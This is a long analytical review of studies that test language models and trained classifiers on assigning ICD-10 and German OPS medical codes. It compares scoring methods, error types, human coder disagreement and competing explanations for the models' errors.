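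PLM-ICD, a specialist classifier for hospital records, did worse than most of the general-purpose models. Its score rose by 13.6 points from exact match to prefix-2 matching, more than any other model's, so many of its wrong codes were in the right part of the ICD classification.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four longer prompts. One gave detailed instructions, including a rule of thumb that human coders use: look for evidence that the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition. Another asked the model to reason step by step, a third combined the two, and a fourth had the model pick out key phrases before coding. All four also asked for each code's description. The effect on exact-match F1 varied widely:

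| Model | Basic prompt | Best longer prompt | Worst longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-3.5v1 | 39.8 | 55.6 (instructions and reasoning) | 42.3 (key phrases) |
| Sonnet-3.5v2 | 43.0 | 50.6 (instructions and reasoning) | 40.5 (reasoning) |
| Haiku-3.5 | 40.1 | 41.4 (instructions and reasoning) | 14.2 (key phrases) |
| Haiku-3 | 41.6 | 40.7 (key phrases) | 27.0 (reasoning) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 35.3 | 34.4 (instructions) | 33.3 (reasoning) |
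| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 20.0 (key phrases) | 12.9 (instructions) |

They conclude that prompting helps models strong enough to follow complex instructions. The two Sonnet models fit that explanation, but LLaMA-3.1-405B gained nothing and Mistral 7B, the weakest model, gained the most. (A score below 1 suggests that Mistral 7B mostly failed to produce usable answers to the basic prompt, so its gain may have little to do with coding.)

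Sonnet-3.5v1's exact-match score rose by 16 points, although none of the prompts contained the code list and the model couldn't have learned new codes from them. Some of its errors under the basic prompt must therefore have come from choosing the wrong conditions or failing to retrieve codes it had already learned. The gap between its exact-match and prefix-2 scores barely changed, from 9.6 points to 9.5.

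### How much of the shortfall near misses explain

With the basic prompt, Sonnet-3.5v2 is 57.0 points short of a perfect exact-match F1. Relaxing the comparison by two levels recovers 10.8 of those points, or about 19%. The other models recover 15% to 22% of their shortfall, except the two weakest, which recover less than 4%. Near misses are common enough to matter, but they don't explain most of the shortfall.

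A fifth of the missing points isn't the same as a fifth of the errors, though. F1 depends on both lists, the model's and the coders'. Suppose the right answer for a note has 10 codes and the model proposes 14, of which 5 are exactly right and 2 are near misses. The exact-match F1 is

2·5 / (14 + 10) = 0.42,

and accepting the near misses raises it to 2·7 / 24 = 0.58. The near misses account for 29% of the missing points, but for 22% of the model's wrong codes (2 of 9) and 40% of the codes it missed (2 of 5). All three figures describe the same answer. In addition, a model that proposes 14 codes where 10 are right can't reach an F1 of 1 however generous the comparison, because 4 codes will always be surplus.

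The remaining four fifths can consist of conditions the model left out, conditions it should not have coded, and codes more than two levels off. The S72.141A answer for a fractured hip belongs in the last group. Such errors may be frequent, since 42% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers in the Mount Sinai lookup test shared just three characters with the right code. But the prefix overlap ratio gives some credit for them, and Sonnet-3.5v2 still scores only 63.7 on it.

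Comparing two lists of codes also doesn't show which wrong code replaced which missed one. Suppose a model codes right knee pain because of a remark about an old injury and misses the left knee pain that brought the patient in. The prefix scores would count this as a confusion of sides. The fifth may therefore include some pairs of unrelated errors, and it leaves out near misses further up the tree.

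### Hospital summaries scored at three levels

The test by Mustafa and colleagues provides a check on that estimate with different notes, models and scoring. They picked ten categories that are common in MIMIC-IV, such as chronic ischaemic heart disease (I25) and sepsis (A41), and drew 150 discharge summaries for each. Eleven models coded all 1,500 summaries. Mustafa and colleagues describe ICD-10 as a tree with five levels but score the answers at only three: the category (I25), the fourth character (I25.4) and the full code (I25.42).

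These are the average F1 scores, in percent, for all diagnoses:

| Model | Reasoning model | Category | Fourth character | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 39.1 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | yes | 31.4 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | no | 28.2 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | no | 24.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen QwQ | yes | 22.4 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 21.5 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
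| GPT o3 Mini | yes | 21.3 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | no | 20.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 17.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 17.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 13.8 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro falls 76.3 points short of a perfect score on full codes. Scoring only the category recovers 15.4 of those points, again about a fifth. For long codes, this comparison is more lenient than prefix-2 because it ignores everything after the third character. Even so, the best model's list of categories is far from matching the human coders' list.

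Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 26% on categories, compared with 22% for the rest. Most of this gap, which Mustafa and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning helps, comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the reasoning models average 22.2% on categories, against 21.6% for the others, and they do worse on full codes, at 8.1% against 8.9%. Among the most closely matched pairs in the table, DeepSeek Reasoner beat DeepSeek Chat at every level, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

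Several features of the design lower all the scores. The models received only the medical terms that a program, cTAKES, had extracted from each summary, with each term's frequency and whether the text affirmed or denied it. This list leaves out the order of events and most of the context that separates a current illness from a past one. The prompt also asked for codes with three characters, a point and three more characters. That format has no room for the seventh character of an injury code and doesn't suit short codes such as I10.

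The loss of context probably hurt coding of the principal diagnosis most, because a coder has to know why the patient was in hospital to choose it. The best scores in the study, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 16.3% for the category of the principal diagnosis and 7.5% for its full code.

### Missed codes on hospital records

Separate figures for precision and recall can show the maximum share of missed codes that could be near misses, even without a partial-credit score. Each near miss consists of one wrong code and one missed code, so if a model misses many more codes than it wrongly assigns, most of the missed codes can't be near misses.

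Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 1,000 full discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, along with the official guidelines, the alphabetical index and the tabular list. The manuals came from 2019, and the sample left out stays with codes that changed in the surrounding years. GPT-5 worked in four set-ups, from a single search of the manuals to a chain of specialised steps:

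| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Principal diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search of the manuals | 52% | 33% | 42.7% |
| Repeated searches | 59% | 37% | 45.7% |
| Browsing with tools | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% |
| Separate steps for index, tabular list, guidelines and audit | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% |

The human coders had assigned an average of 12.85 codes per stay. With repeated searches, GPT-5 found about 4.8 of them, missed about 8.1, and added 3.3 wrong codes. Even if every wrong code were a near miss for a different missed code, GPT-5 would have given nothing close to the other 4.8, or 59% of the codes it missed.

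The results were similar for GPT-4o without any manuals. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted it to code 500 MIMIC-IV summaries and measured a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.24. For every 100 codes the human coders assigned, it got 24 right, missed 76 and proposed 27 wrong ones. Even if each wrong code was a near miss for a different missed code, the other 49 missed codes were not near misses.

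MIMIC's missing documents could explain part of this, since its codes cover the entire stay. Chen and colleagues also used MDACE, a set of MIMIC records in which annotators marked the evidence for each code. GPT-4o's recall on MDACE's diagnosis codes was no better, at 0.25. It proposed more wrong codes, and by the same arithmetic at least 34 of every 75 missed codes could not be paired with a wrong one. If the evidence was in the records, missing documents can hardly be the whole reason.

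The prompt can also lower recall. Soni and colleagues told GPT-5 to omit codes with unclear support rather than guess. On short outpatient notes, recall can instead exceed precision. Chen and colleagues reprint a result for a step-by-step prompt on ACI-Bench with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.50, and Yuan and colleagues also observed that their models tended to code too much. Whether a model codes too much or too little seems to depend on the notes and the instructions as well as on the model's knowledge of ICD.

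Soni and colleagues looked at 25 of the tool-browsing runs that ended in a wrong set of codes and labelled each by its first error. In 22 runs, GPT-5 lost consistency, usually because it had settled early on the wrong term or the wrong family of codes. A wrong family is a larger mistake than a wrong final character. In the other 3 runs, GPT-5 stopped before it had worked through the secondary diagnoses. The sample is small, and the labels don't cover later errors in each run.

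The headline result is that GPT-5 got the complete set of codes right in no more than 1% of cases. This makes the model look worse than it is, because a single wrong code makes the whole set wrong. A coder who agreed with the reference on each of 13 codes 90% of the time, independently, would match the full set in only about a quarter of cases (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

Trained classifiers also miss codes without assigning a related code instead. Falis examined the remaining errors of CAML, a 2018 classifier trained on MIMIC-III, and tried to match wrong codes with missed codes from the same family. Averaged over the code families, about 90% of the entries involved a code with no match in its family, which Falis interprets as a sign that CAML assigns too few codes. Rare codes weigh heavily in this average, and a classifier seldom assigns a code that hardly appears in its training data.

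### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the newest models with published results on clinical notes. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, compared it with three classifiers trained on MIMIC-IV. The table gives micro-F1 in percent. The two Opus rows show results from different prompts.

| System | ACI-Bench notes | MIMIC-IV summaries | Real primary-care visits |
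|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, two-step prompt | 44.9 | 42.8 | 32.0 |
| Opus 4.6, single draft | 43.9 | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| LAAT (classifier) | 32.2 | 58.1 | – |
| CAML (classifier) | 21.2 | 52.5 | – |
| MultiResCNN (classifier) | 20.9 | 55.3 | – |

The classifiers score 10 to 16 points higher than Opus 4.6 on records from the hospital that supplied their training data, but score lower by a similar or larger margin on outpatient notes from elsewhere. Opus 4.6 scores about the same on both. This is consistent with the classifiers learning one hospital's coding habits along with the codes.

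Its score on ACI-Bench is also close to the 43.0 that Sonnet-3.5v2 reached in the test by Yuan and colleagues, who drew on the same collection. The two groups may have used different notes and human codes, so the newer model may still be better.

Cohen and colleagues mainly studied the effect of letting a model ask for missing information. After a first draft, Opus 4.6 could ask a simulated clinician up to five short questions. The clinician knew the right codes and their descriptions but could not reveal the codes. F1 rose from 31.4 to 44.3 on the real visits and from 41.9 to 47.6 on the MIMIC-IV summaries. Part of the shortfall on real visits therefore comes from facts that the model did not have or did not pick up. A real clinician would probably produce a smaller gain, because the simulated one could steer the model towards the codes it already knew were right.

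Another of their tests, on a synthetic set called ICD-Synth, comes close to a lookup test because the text spells out the diagnoses and leaves the model little to interpret. Opus 4.6 scored 81.1 on a part of the set that apparently draws on codes found in MIMIC, and 43.8 on a part that appears to cover the full list. So this 2026 model, like GPT-4 in the Mount Sinai test, seems to do far better on common codes than on rare ones.

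Cohen and colleagues attribute the low score on the full list to the final step from description to code, where the model writes codes that are close but wrong. Their example is M54.50 in place of M54.5, for low back pain. But ICD-10-CM divided M54.5 into longer codes, including M54.50, in October 2021, so Opus 4.6 gave the current code and the answer key was out of date. It is unclear how many of the other near misses also come from an outdated answer key.

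### Two studies with much higher scores

Some studies report scores above 85%, and their designs explain most of the difference. Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026), in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had models find heart and lung symptoms and give their codes. On 500 notes, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reached a micro-F1 of 0.87, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.69.

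The task involved only the codes from R00 to R09, and the prompt listed them with their definitions. Answers were scored on their first three characters, so the models were in effect choosing among eight categories. One module extracted the symptoms, another assigned the codes, and a filter removed any answer that contained words such as "possible" or "implied". Only 69 of the 500 notes had a relevant symptom, with an average of 1.33 each, so recall was measured on about 92 symptoms.

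Matching codes on only their first three characters hid some clinical errors. In one note, Llama coded extra heartbeats as R00.1, the code for a slow heartbeat. This counted as correct because the right code also starts with R00. Bai and colleagues themselves call the mapping clinically incorrect.

Llama's score on 93 development notes rose across versions of their prompt, from 0.41 with plain instructions to 0.70 with the code list, 0.74 when the prompt also forbade assumptions, and 0.89 with the two modules and the filter. The first increase is hard to interpret as a test of code knowledge, because with plain instructions Llama also returned diagnosis codes such as I10 (high blood pressure), which are real but outside the study's range. The list showed Llama which codes were in range as well as how to write them.

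*AI integration in nephrology* (Abdelgadir, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on an even narrower task. Two kidney specialists wrote 100 short cases on common conditions and agreed on the single best code for each. The researchers asked ChatGPT twice, two weeks apart, for the most suitable code. GPT-4 was right in 99 cases both times, and GPT-3.5 was right in 91 the first time and 87 the second.

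Each case had one expected code, so a model couldn't lose points for missing a secondary diagnosis or adding an unnecessary one. The people who wrote the cases also chose the answers, so each case presumably pointed clearly to its code, which real notes often don't. Abdelgadir and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Mount Sinai's mainly to their focus on one specialty, their use of clinical scenarios instead of official descriptions, and their request for a single code. They also suggest that a later version of GPT-4 may have helped.

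The choice of common conditions is probably at least as important. The only case GPT-4 got wrong, in both rounds, was Bartter syndrome, a rare inherited kidney disorder.

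## The errors that expert reviewers find

A score shows how many codes are wrong but not why. To find the reasons, someone who knows the coding rules has to compare the model's answer with the note. Yuan and colleagues did this with their outpatient notes. Two other reviews cover errors in coding German operation reports and errors made by models small enough to run on a laptop.

The table sorts the errors by what went wrong. The last column marks the errors a model could avoid if it had information on how ICD codes nest and combine.

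| Group | What went wrong | Example | Could knowledge of code structure prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Wrong side | M25.561 (right knee pain) for a painful left knee | Yes |
| Structure | Wrong complication | I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) for I11.9 (without it) | Only if the model read the note correctly |
| Structure | Too general to bill | M62.83 (muscle spasm) for M62.830 (spasm of the back) | Yes |
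| Structure | Extra character | N17.9 (acute kidney injury) with a seventh character added | Yes |
| Structure | Fabricated code | Z99.999W | Partly |
| Coding rules | Symptom coded beside the disease that explains it | R26.2 (difficulty walking) with M51.27 (displaced disc) | No |
| Coding rules | Suspected condition coded as confirmed | J18.9 (pneumonia) for "possible pneumonia" in an outpatient note | No |
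| Reading | Misread test result | A diabetes code based on an ordinary haemoglobin result | No |
| Reading | Misunderstood procedure | A skull repair code for putting back the patient's own bone | No |
| Selection | Surplus code | A plausible code for a condition that did not need one | No |
| Selection | Missed code | Dehydration left out after a fall | No |

Most of the specific examples are answers that models gave. Yuan and colleagues use two others, I11.0 and M62.83, to explain the code tree. The pneumonia case is invented, because Yuan and colleagues describe that error without giving a code.

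They don't report how many answers they examined or how many contained each error. One clear case shows that a kind of error occurs, but chosen examples can't show how common it is.

### Errors of structure

In the knee case, the model wrote the correct description, pain in the left knee, beside the code for the right knee. It had read the note correctly, and its only mistake was the last character of the code, which gives the side. A model that misread the side in the note would produce the same code, but better knowledge of ICD would not prevent that error. A reviewer who sees only the code can't tell which error occurred.

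In another of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a model returned R78.71, an abnormal level of lead in the blood, when the right code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry. They don't give the model's description, so the model may have added the detail about lead, or it may have understood the finding but picked the wrong code.

They also report that most near misses go wrong in the last two levels of the tree, where the error is typically in the side of the body or a complication. This is nearly true by the definition of a near miss.

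To choose between I11.0 and I11.9, a model first has to read whether the patient has heart failure. It also has to know the coding rule that combines high blood pressure and heart failure under I11 instead of reporting I10 for the blood pressure. Then it needs to know that the final 0 means "with heart failure" and the final 9 means "without".

The extra character on N17.9 is the clearest case of a model composing a code where it shouldn't. ICD-10-CM uses seventh characters for injuries and in a few other parts of the classification, but the code for acute kidney injury is complete at four characters. The word "injury" may have misled the model, although ICD-10-CM classifies the condition as a kidney disease.

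Some fabricated codes break a rule of the coding system. Z99.999W, for example, uses the real category Z99, for dependence on machines and devices. No code in that category ends in a letter, so a model that had learned its structure would not produce this one. Other fabricated codes, such as M62.832, break no rule and can be detected only by checking the official list.

A code that is too general to bill is easier to catch, because a program can look up whether it has more specific subdivisions. People make this error too. For example, the answer key used to grade Claude Opus 4.6 included the outdated code M54.5.

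### Errors of coding rules and of reading

M51.27 (a displaced disc in the lower back) and R26.2 (difficulty walking) are both real, billable codes, and both may be true of the patient. Reporting them together is a mistake because the displaced disc already explains the difficulty walking. The coding agent in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) is instructed, similarly, not to code symptoms integral to a confirmed diagnosis. Deciding which symptoms are integral takes judgement, though. Many people with a displaced disc walk normally, so another coder might defend R26.2.

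The two codes are in different chapters, and their positions in the tree don't connect them. A model that has memorized every code could still report both.

Coders ignore suspected conditions in American outpatient notes but not in hospital records, as *Code Like Humans* (2025) points out. For an outpatient with a cough and "possible pneumonia", the coder reports the cough, but the same words at the end of a hospital stay can justify the pneumonia code. A model therefore needs to know what kind of note it is coding, and the code list doesn't include that information.

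In the haemoglobin case, the model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c. The ordinary test measures how much of this oxygen-carrying protein is in the blood. A1c is the percentage of the protein that has sugar attached, and doctors use it to diagnose diabetes. A normal haemoglobin of 13 grams per decilitre, misread this way, becomes an alarming A1c of 13%.

The model also broke the rule that coders record only the clinician's diagnoses. Even if the A1c had really been 13%, a coder could not have added diabetes from that number alone. Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear how common such misreadings are.

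### Surplus codes and attempts to count

Yuan and colleagues describe the extra codes their models assign as plausible but unnecessary. They prefer extra codes to missing ones because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. That holds only if a coder checks the answer, since an unchecked extra code goes on the claim.

Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *LearnActCoder*, did count kinds of error. They had GPT-5 code 25 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and compared its answers with the hospital's diagnosis and procedure codes. The two lists differed in 1,028 places, about 41 per summary:

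| Kind of error | Surplus codes | Missed codes | Share of all mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence apparently not in the summary | 13 | 243 | 24.9% |
| Unsupported or unnecessary code | 227 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Documented condition missed | 0 | 211 | 20.5% |
| Wrong type of code | 110 | 23 | 12.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 64 | 67 | 12.7% |
| Other or invalid | 63 | 7 | 6.8% |

Structural errors would mostly fall in the last two rows, which together make up 19.6% of the mismatches. Even if every case in those rows were a structural error, about four fifths of the mismatches would have another explanation. The "wrong type" row mainly concerns procedure codes, for which hospitals and individual doctors follow different billing conventions.

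These counts are rough because a language model, not a professional coder, sorted the errors. It also had access to the hospital's codes, and it had to classify each missing code as either GPT-5's error or a gap in the summary. If it attributed too many to gaps in the summary, GPT-5 missed more documented conditions than the table shows.

Trained classifiers make a similar mix of errors. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, used a program to sort the errors of six classifiers on MIMIC-IV. Extra codes made up 33–36% of the errors and near misses roughly 9–11%. The classifiers chose from a fixed list of 7,942 codes, so they couldn't fabricate any, but they still confused neighbouring ones.

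### German procedure codes for brain tumours

The best comparison of models with professional coders comes from brain surgery. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 operations at Leipzig University Hospital to remove a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. German hospitals record operations with national procedure codes called OPS, which largely determine what they earn for a surgical case. The surgeon enters the codes first, and a professional coder revises them.

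The models were GPT-4o and GPT CodeMedic, a custom version of ChatGPT for medical coding. Each received the operation report, the OPS catalogue and the department's list of frequently used codes.

Lehmann and colleagues judged coding by two standards. "Sufficient" coding had the right code for the procedure, the right code for the route into the skull, and no codes for anything the report did not describe. "Optimal" coding also had every additional code that could raise the payment, such as those for microsurgery or for monitoring the nerves during the operation.

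| | Sufficient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | 100% | 94% |
| Surgeons | 99% | 69% |
| GPT CodeMedic | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | about 71% |

(The last figure is a reconstruction from the study's significance tests.)

Professional coders beat both models on both standards. GPT CodeMedic beat the surgeons on optimal coding, but its prompt helped it with nerve monitoring, and inaccurate or missing codes for that monitoring accounted for 84% of the surgeons' errors. The researchers had added a note about the monitoring to the models' prompt because operation reports at Leipzig don't routinely mention it.

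Wrong procedure codes made up 66–80% of the models' errors. The most common was the code for cranioplasty, the repair of a defect in the skull. To reach a meningioma, the surgeon cuts out a piece of bone and puts it back at the end. When a report described this last step in detail, the models tended to add the cranioplasty code, although the step is a normal part of closing the skull.

The cranioplasty code exists, so checking it against the catalogue would not have exposed the error. The German health insurers' medical service reviews a share of cases and can challenge such a code, cut the payment and impose a fine. Surplus codes are therefore more serious in Germany than Yuan and colleagues describe.

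The models also invented codes even though they had the catalogue. For example, one model gave 5-830.4 as the code for stopping bleeding with an electric current. Lehmann and colleagues report a rate of invented codes of 7% for GPT CodeMedic and 15% for GPT-4o. They attribute the specialised version's lower rate to its training, but with only 100 reports the difference could be due to chance.

The operations were relatively easy to code. Lehmann and colleagues excluded tumours in several areas, including the spine and the back of the skull, and describe coding for this kind of surgery as generally straightforward and standardised. Professional coders made few errors, mostly omitting the code for a tumour that had come back.

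### Small models on a laptop

Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, tested models that a clinic could run without sending patient data to an outside company. Two doctors wrote five fictional notes, and one of the researchers took an eight-week medical coding course to help get the codes right. Five models, each with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, coded every note, giving 25 outputs.

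Only 3 of the 25 answers (12%) were correct, and all three were J02.0, the code for strep throat. The code for dehydration, E86.0, appeared twice among the wrong codes. With so few notes, this result is weak evidence about small models in general.

One note described a 79-year-old woman who fell, hit her face on a dresser and spent the night on the floor. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 named four of the five expected diagnoses (the fall, the bruised face, the muscle breakdown and the kidney injury), but for the codes it wrote only the letters I, E and A. Similarly, the larger models in the lookup tests often failed to produce the right code even when given its official description.

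Hartnett and colleagues sort the failures into five groups, only one of which concerns ICD codes. The other four are broken output formats, failure to copy the note word for word, answers copied from the examples in the prompt, and crashes or endless loops. In one test, Phi-4 gave a nearly correct code for strep throat but attached a comment to it, and the researchers counted the answer as wrong.

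They suggest that limited internal representations of ICD-10's structure and a lack of specialised training may explain the wrong codes. They also write that no logical pattern lets a person work out a code without the manual. If that is right, a good grasp of the structure would not have been enough to produce most of the codes.

### Models and people on the same records

Before their test of eleven models, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi compared GPT-4 with five clinical coders in *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents*. The coders had over 30 years of experience between them. For each of 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the researchers asked whether a particular three-character category applied. GPT-4 answered 22% correctly, the same as the median coder. The five coders scored 47%, 35%, 22%, 15% and 10%.

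The choice of summaries explains why the scores are so low. Each came from a patient whose principal diagnosis was in the category, and two automatic methods had missed that diagnosis. Answering yes every time would therefore have scored 100%. The test measured how readily GPT-4 and the coders accepted a diagnosis on weak evidence. It couldn't detect extra codes, and because it stopped at the category, it couldn't detect errors in the side of the body or the complication.

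The coders' results are better evidence about the records than about GPT-4. Three of the five coders recognised none of the 32 sepsis cases. Mustafa and colleagues put this down mainly to the limited information in the summaries, since the coders had no other documents and couldn't ask the doctors. A model that misses a code on such a record may be making the same reasonable judgement as a professional coder.

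Other studies compare models with clinicians instead of coders. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Klang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 could consult retrieved reference material, reviewers preferred its codes for emergency visits to the treating staff's. As in Leipzig, this doesn't show that a model would beat professional coders.

Hospitals may care more about how coders perform with a model's help than about how the model performs alone. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran a 13-week randomised trial in Taiwan in which ten certified coders worked by hand or with suggestions from one of three models trained for the task. The suggestions made coding significantly faster without loss of accuracy. Since the coders made the final decisions, the trial doesn't show what errors the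 models would have made alone.

### How often human coders disagree

All these figures depend on human codes, and two competent coders often produce different lists for the same note. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurement of this disagreement because it covers the public ACI-Bench notes that other researchers use to test models. Two teams had independently coded the same 110 notes, and one set was the expert codes from Yuan and colleagues' study.

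Shing and colleagues divided the number of codes the two teams shared by the number of different codes they used between them, a measure called Jaccard similarity. The average over the notes was 73%. If J is the similarity for one note, then scoring one team against the other gives

F1 = 2J / (1 + J).

An average J of 0.73 corresponds to an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.84, so a model that coded as well as either team would still score well below 1.

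Two other clinical coders then checked every code on both lists. They judged 202 of 225 codes (89.8%) in Yuan and colleagues' set to be defensible, and 197 of 228 (86.4%) in the other. So about one in ten of the expert codes behind Yuan and colleagues' scores may be wrong, despite the double coding and arbitration.

Removing the codes that failed the check raised the similarity only to 77%. Shing and colleagues conclude that the rest of the gap is a difference in style, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to code and how much evidence to require. For one note, the first team chose K59.09 (other constipation) and Z28.310 (not vaccinated against COVID-19), while the second chose K59.00 (unspecified constipation) and G82.50 (quadriplegia). The lists share no codes, yet a professional auditor accepted all four. If K59.00 were the reference, exact-match scoring would count K59.09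 as wrong and partial-credit scoring would count it as a near miss, even though it was a legitimate choice here.

The audit doesn't fully support the conclusion about style, because the auditors checked the codes on each list but did not look for missing codes. If one team reported the quadriplegia and the other should have done so too, the difference is due to an omission rather than style.

Agreement in other studies varies with the task and the measure. In *RuCCoD* (2025), a set of Russian records, at least two annotators agreed on only 50% of the different codes proposed. Chen, Hsu and Chen cite agreement of 60–80% between coders on complex cases. Agreement is easier with a shorter list of codes. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, two people coded family doctors' diagnoses with only 105 codes and reached a kappa of at least 0.81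 on 69 of those codes.

Models still agree with human coders less than the coders agree with each other. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 47.7 against Yuan and colleagues' codes and 45.8 against the other team's. A more carefully written prompt raised both scores to about 60.

Shing and colleagues then added a description of each team's coding habits to the plain prompt. To write it, they had a language model rate a sample of the team's coded notes on scales such as whether the coders reported only the main complaint or every documented problem. The description contained no code list, but it raised the scores to 69.6 and 65.9, near the low end of the range for agreement between the two teams. Much of the original gap on these notes therefore came from decisions about what to code. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the same method lowered F1 from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and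 colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient notes with two or three codes each, didn't suit hospital stays with more than fourteen.

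## Whether ignorance of code structure causes the errors

A structural error in a code can have causes other than ignorance of the structure. The model that described left knee pain correctly but wrote M25.561, the code for the right knee, may not have learned that the last character gives the side. It may also have seen M25.561 far more often than M25.562 in training, or its tokenizer may have put the last digit in the same token as the digits before it. All three causes would produce the same wrong code, so sorting errors by type doesn't identify their cause.

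### The claim and its source

Dwivedi, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) make this claim most plainly in *Representation Learning of Structured Data for Medical Foundation Models*, where they blame many of the models' wrong codes on an "inability to fully comprehend the hierarchical and compositional aspects" of the coding system. This implies that the models don't fully grasp that codes with the same beginning belong together, or that single characters add a meaning of their own. It also implies that this lack of knowledge causes many of the errors. If it does, a model that had the knowledge and was otherwise the same would make clearly fewer errors.

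Other papers make weaker claims. Soroush and colleagues say the error patterns suggest that the models have an incomplete internal representation of the coding rules. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that language models struggle to interpret and generate code strings.

For their version, Dwivedi and colleagues cite Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* That study did not test what GPT-3.5 knows about code structure. It had the model code 7,851 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. It also gave the model lists of official code descriptions, told it to write a summary from each list, and had it code its own text. The scores, in percent, were far apart:

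| Text that GPT-3.5 coded | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real summaries | 9.5 | 33.5 | 14.8 |
| Its own summaries, with the descriptions in the prompt | 59.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 |

GPT-3.5's knowledge of code structure was the same in both tests, so ignorance of structure can't explain the 33-point gap between them. On real summaries, it output about three and a half codes for every code the hospital had assigned. Falis and colleagues conclude that it does much worse when a note doesn't name the condition explicitly or words it in an unusual way. Partial credit for codes in the right family raised its F1 on real summaries to at most 17.1, and they infer that its wrong codes were more likely to lie outside the right family. The cited study is therefore better evidence against than for the claim that ignorance of code structure causes GPT-3.5's errors on hospital notes.

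In the other row, GPT-3.5 missed about six codes in ten even with the official descriptions in its prompt. Ignorance of code structure could be part of the reason, but so could poor memory for individual codes.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Ignorance of structure competes with other explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
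|---|---|
| Tokens cut codes at meaningless places | Models whose tokens follow the characters of a code do better than models whose tokens don't |
| The model seldom saw rare codes in training | Common codes come out right and rare ones wrong, whatever their length |
| The model memorises codes one by one and does not assemble them | The model fails on any code it has not met, even if it knows every part |
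| The model lacks the coding rules or misreads the note | Errors are frequent on notes, less frequent when the model gets a description, and often far from the right code |

Several of these explanations can hold for the same model. Only the memorising explanation amounts to full ignorance of structure, and poor tokenisation would be one reason for that ignorance. A model that knew the code tree perfectly could still misread.

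### Misread notes and missing rules

The best-supported explanations for errors on clinical notes are that models misread the notes and miss coding rules. Soni and colleagues describe the code hierarchy as one of several resources that coding requires, along with the index and the guidelines, so a model that knew the hierarchy perfectly could still choose wrong codes.

Mustafa and colleagues chose categories that are common in MIMIC-IV, so rarity at the hospital can't explain why the models' F1 stayed near zero for Y92 and Z51. The models did better on I25, chronic ischaemic heart disease. Y92 records where an injury happened and Z51 covers care such as chemotherapy sessions, so neither names a disease. To report them, a model has to know that the coding rules call for them and notice the relevant facts. The list of extracted medical terms used in this test may well have left those facts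 out.

Most models also did badly on the lookup tests, which include no note to misread, so misreading notes cannot be the only cause of the errors.

### Tokens

The idea that tokenization causes the errors is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Dwivedi and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up code, AC310, which a tokenizer might split into AC and 310, or into AC, 3 and 10. They built a model, UniStruct, with its own tokenizer to predict a patient's new codes. Its recall among the seven top-ranked codes was 0.792, compared with 0.561 for a model that used only the current note.

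But the experiment doesn't test whether splitting codes in the wrong places causes wrong codes, because neither model split codes. UniStruct treats each code as a single unit and merges codes that often occur together, such as a drug and a diagnosis, into one token. The comparison model gave each code its own token and reached 0.774. Merging therefore added 0.018, and the patient's earlier codes, which both models could see, added the rest.

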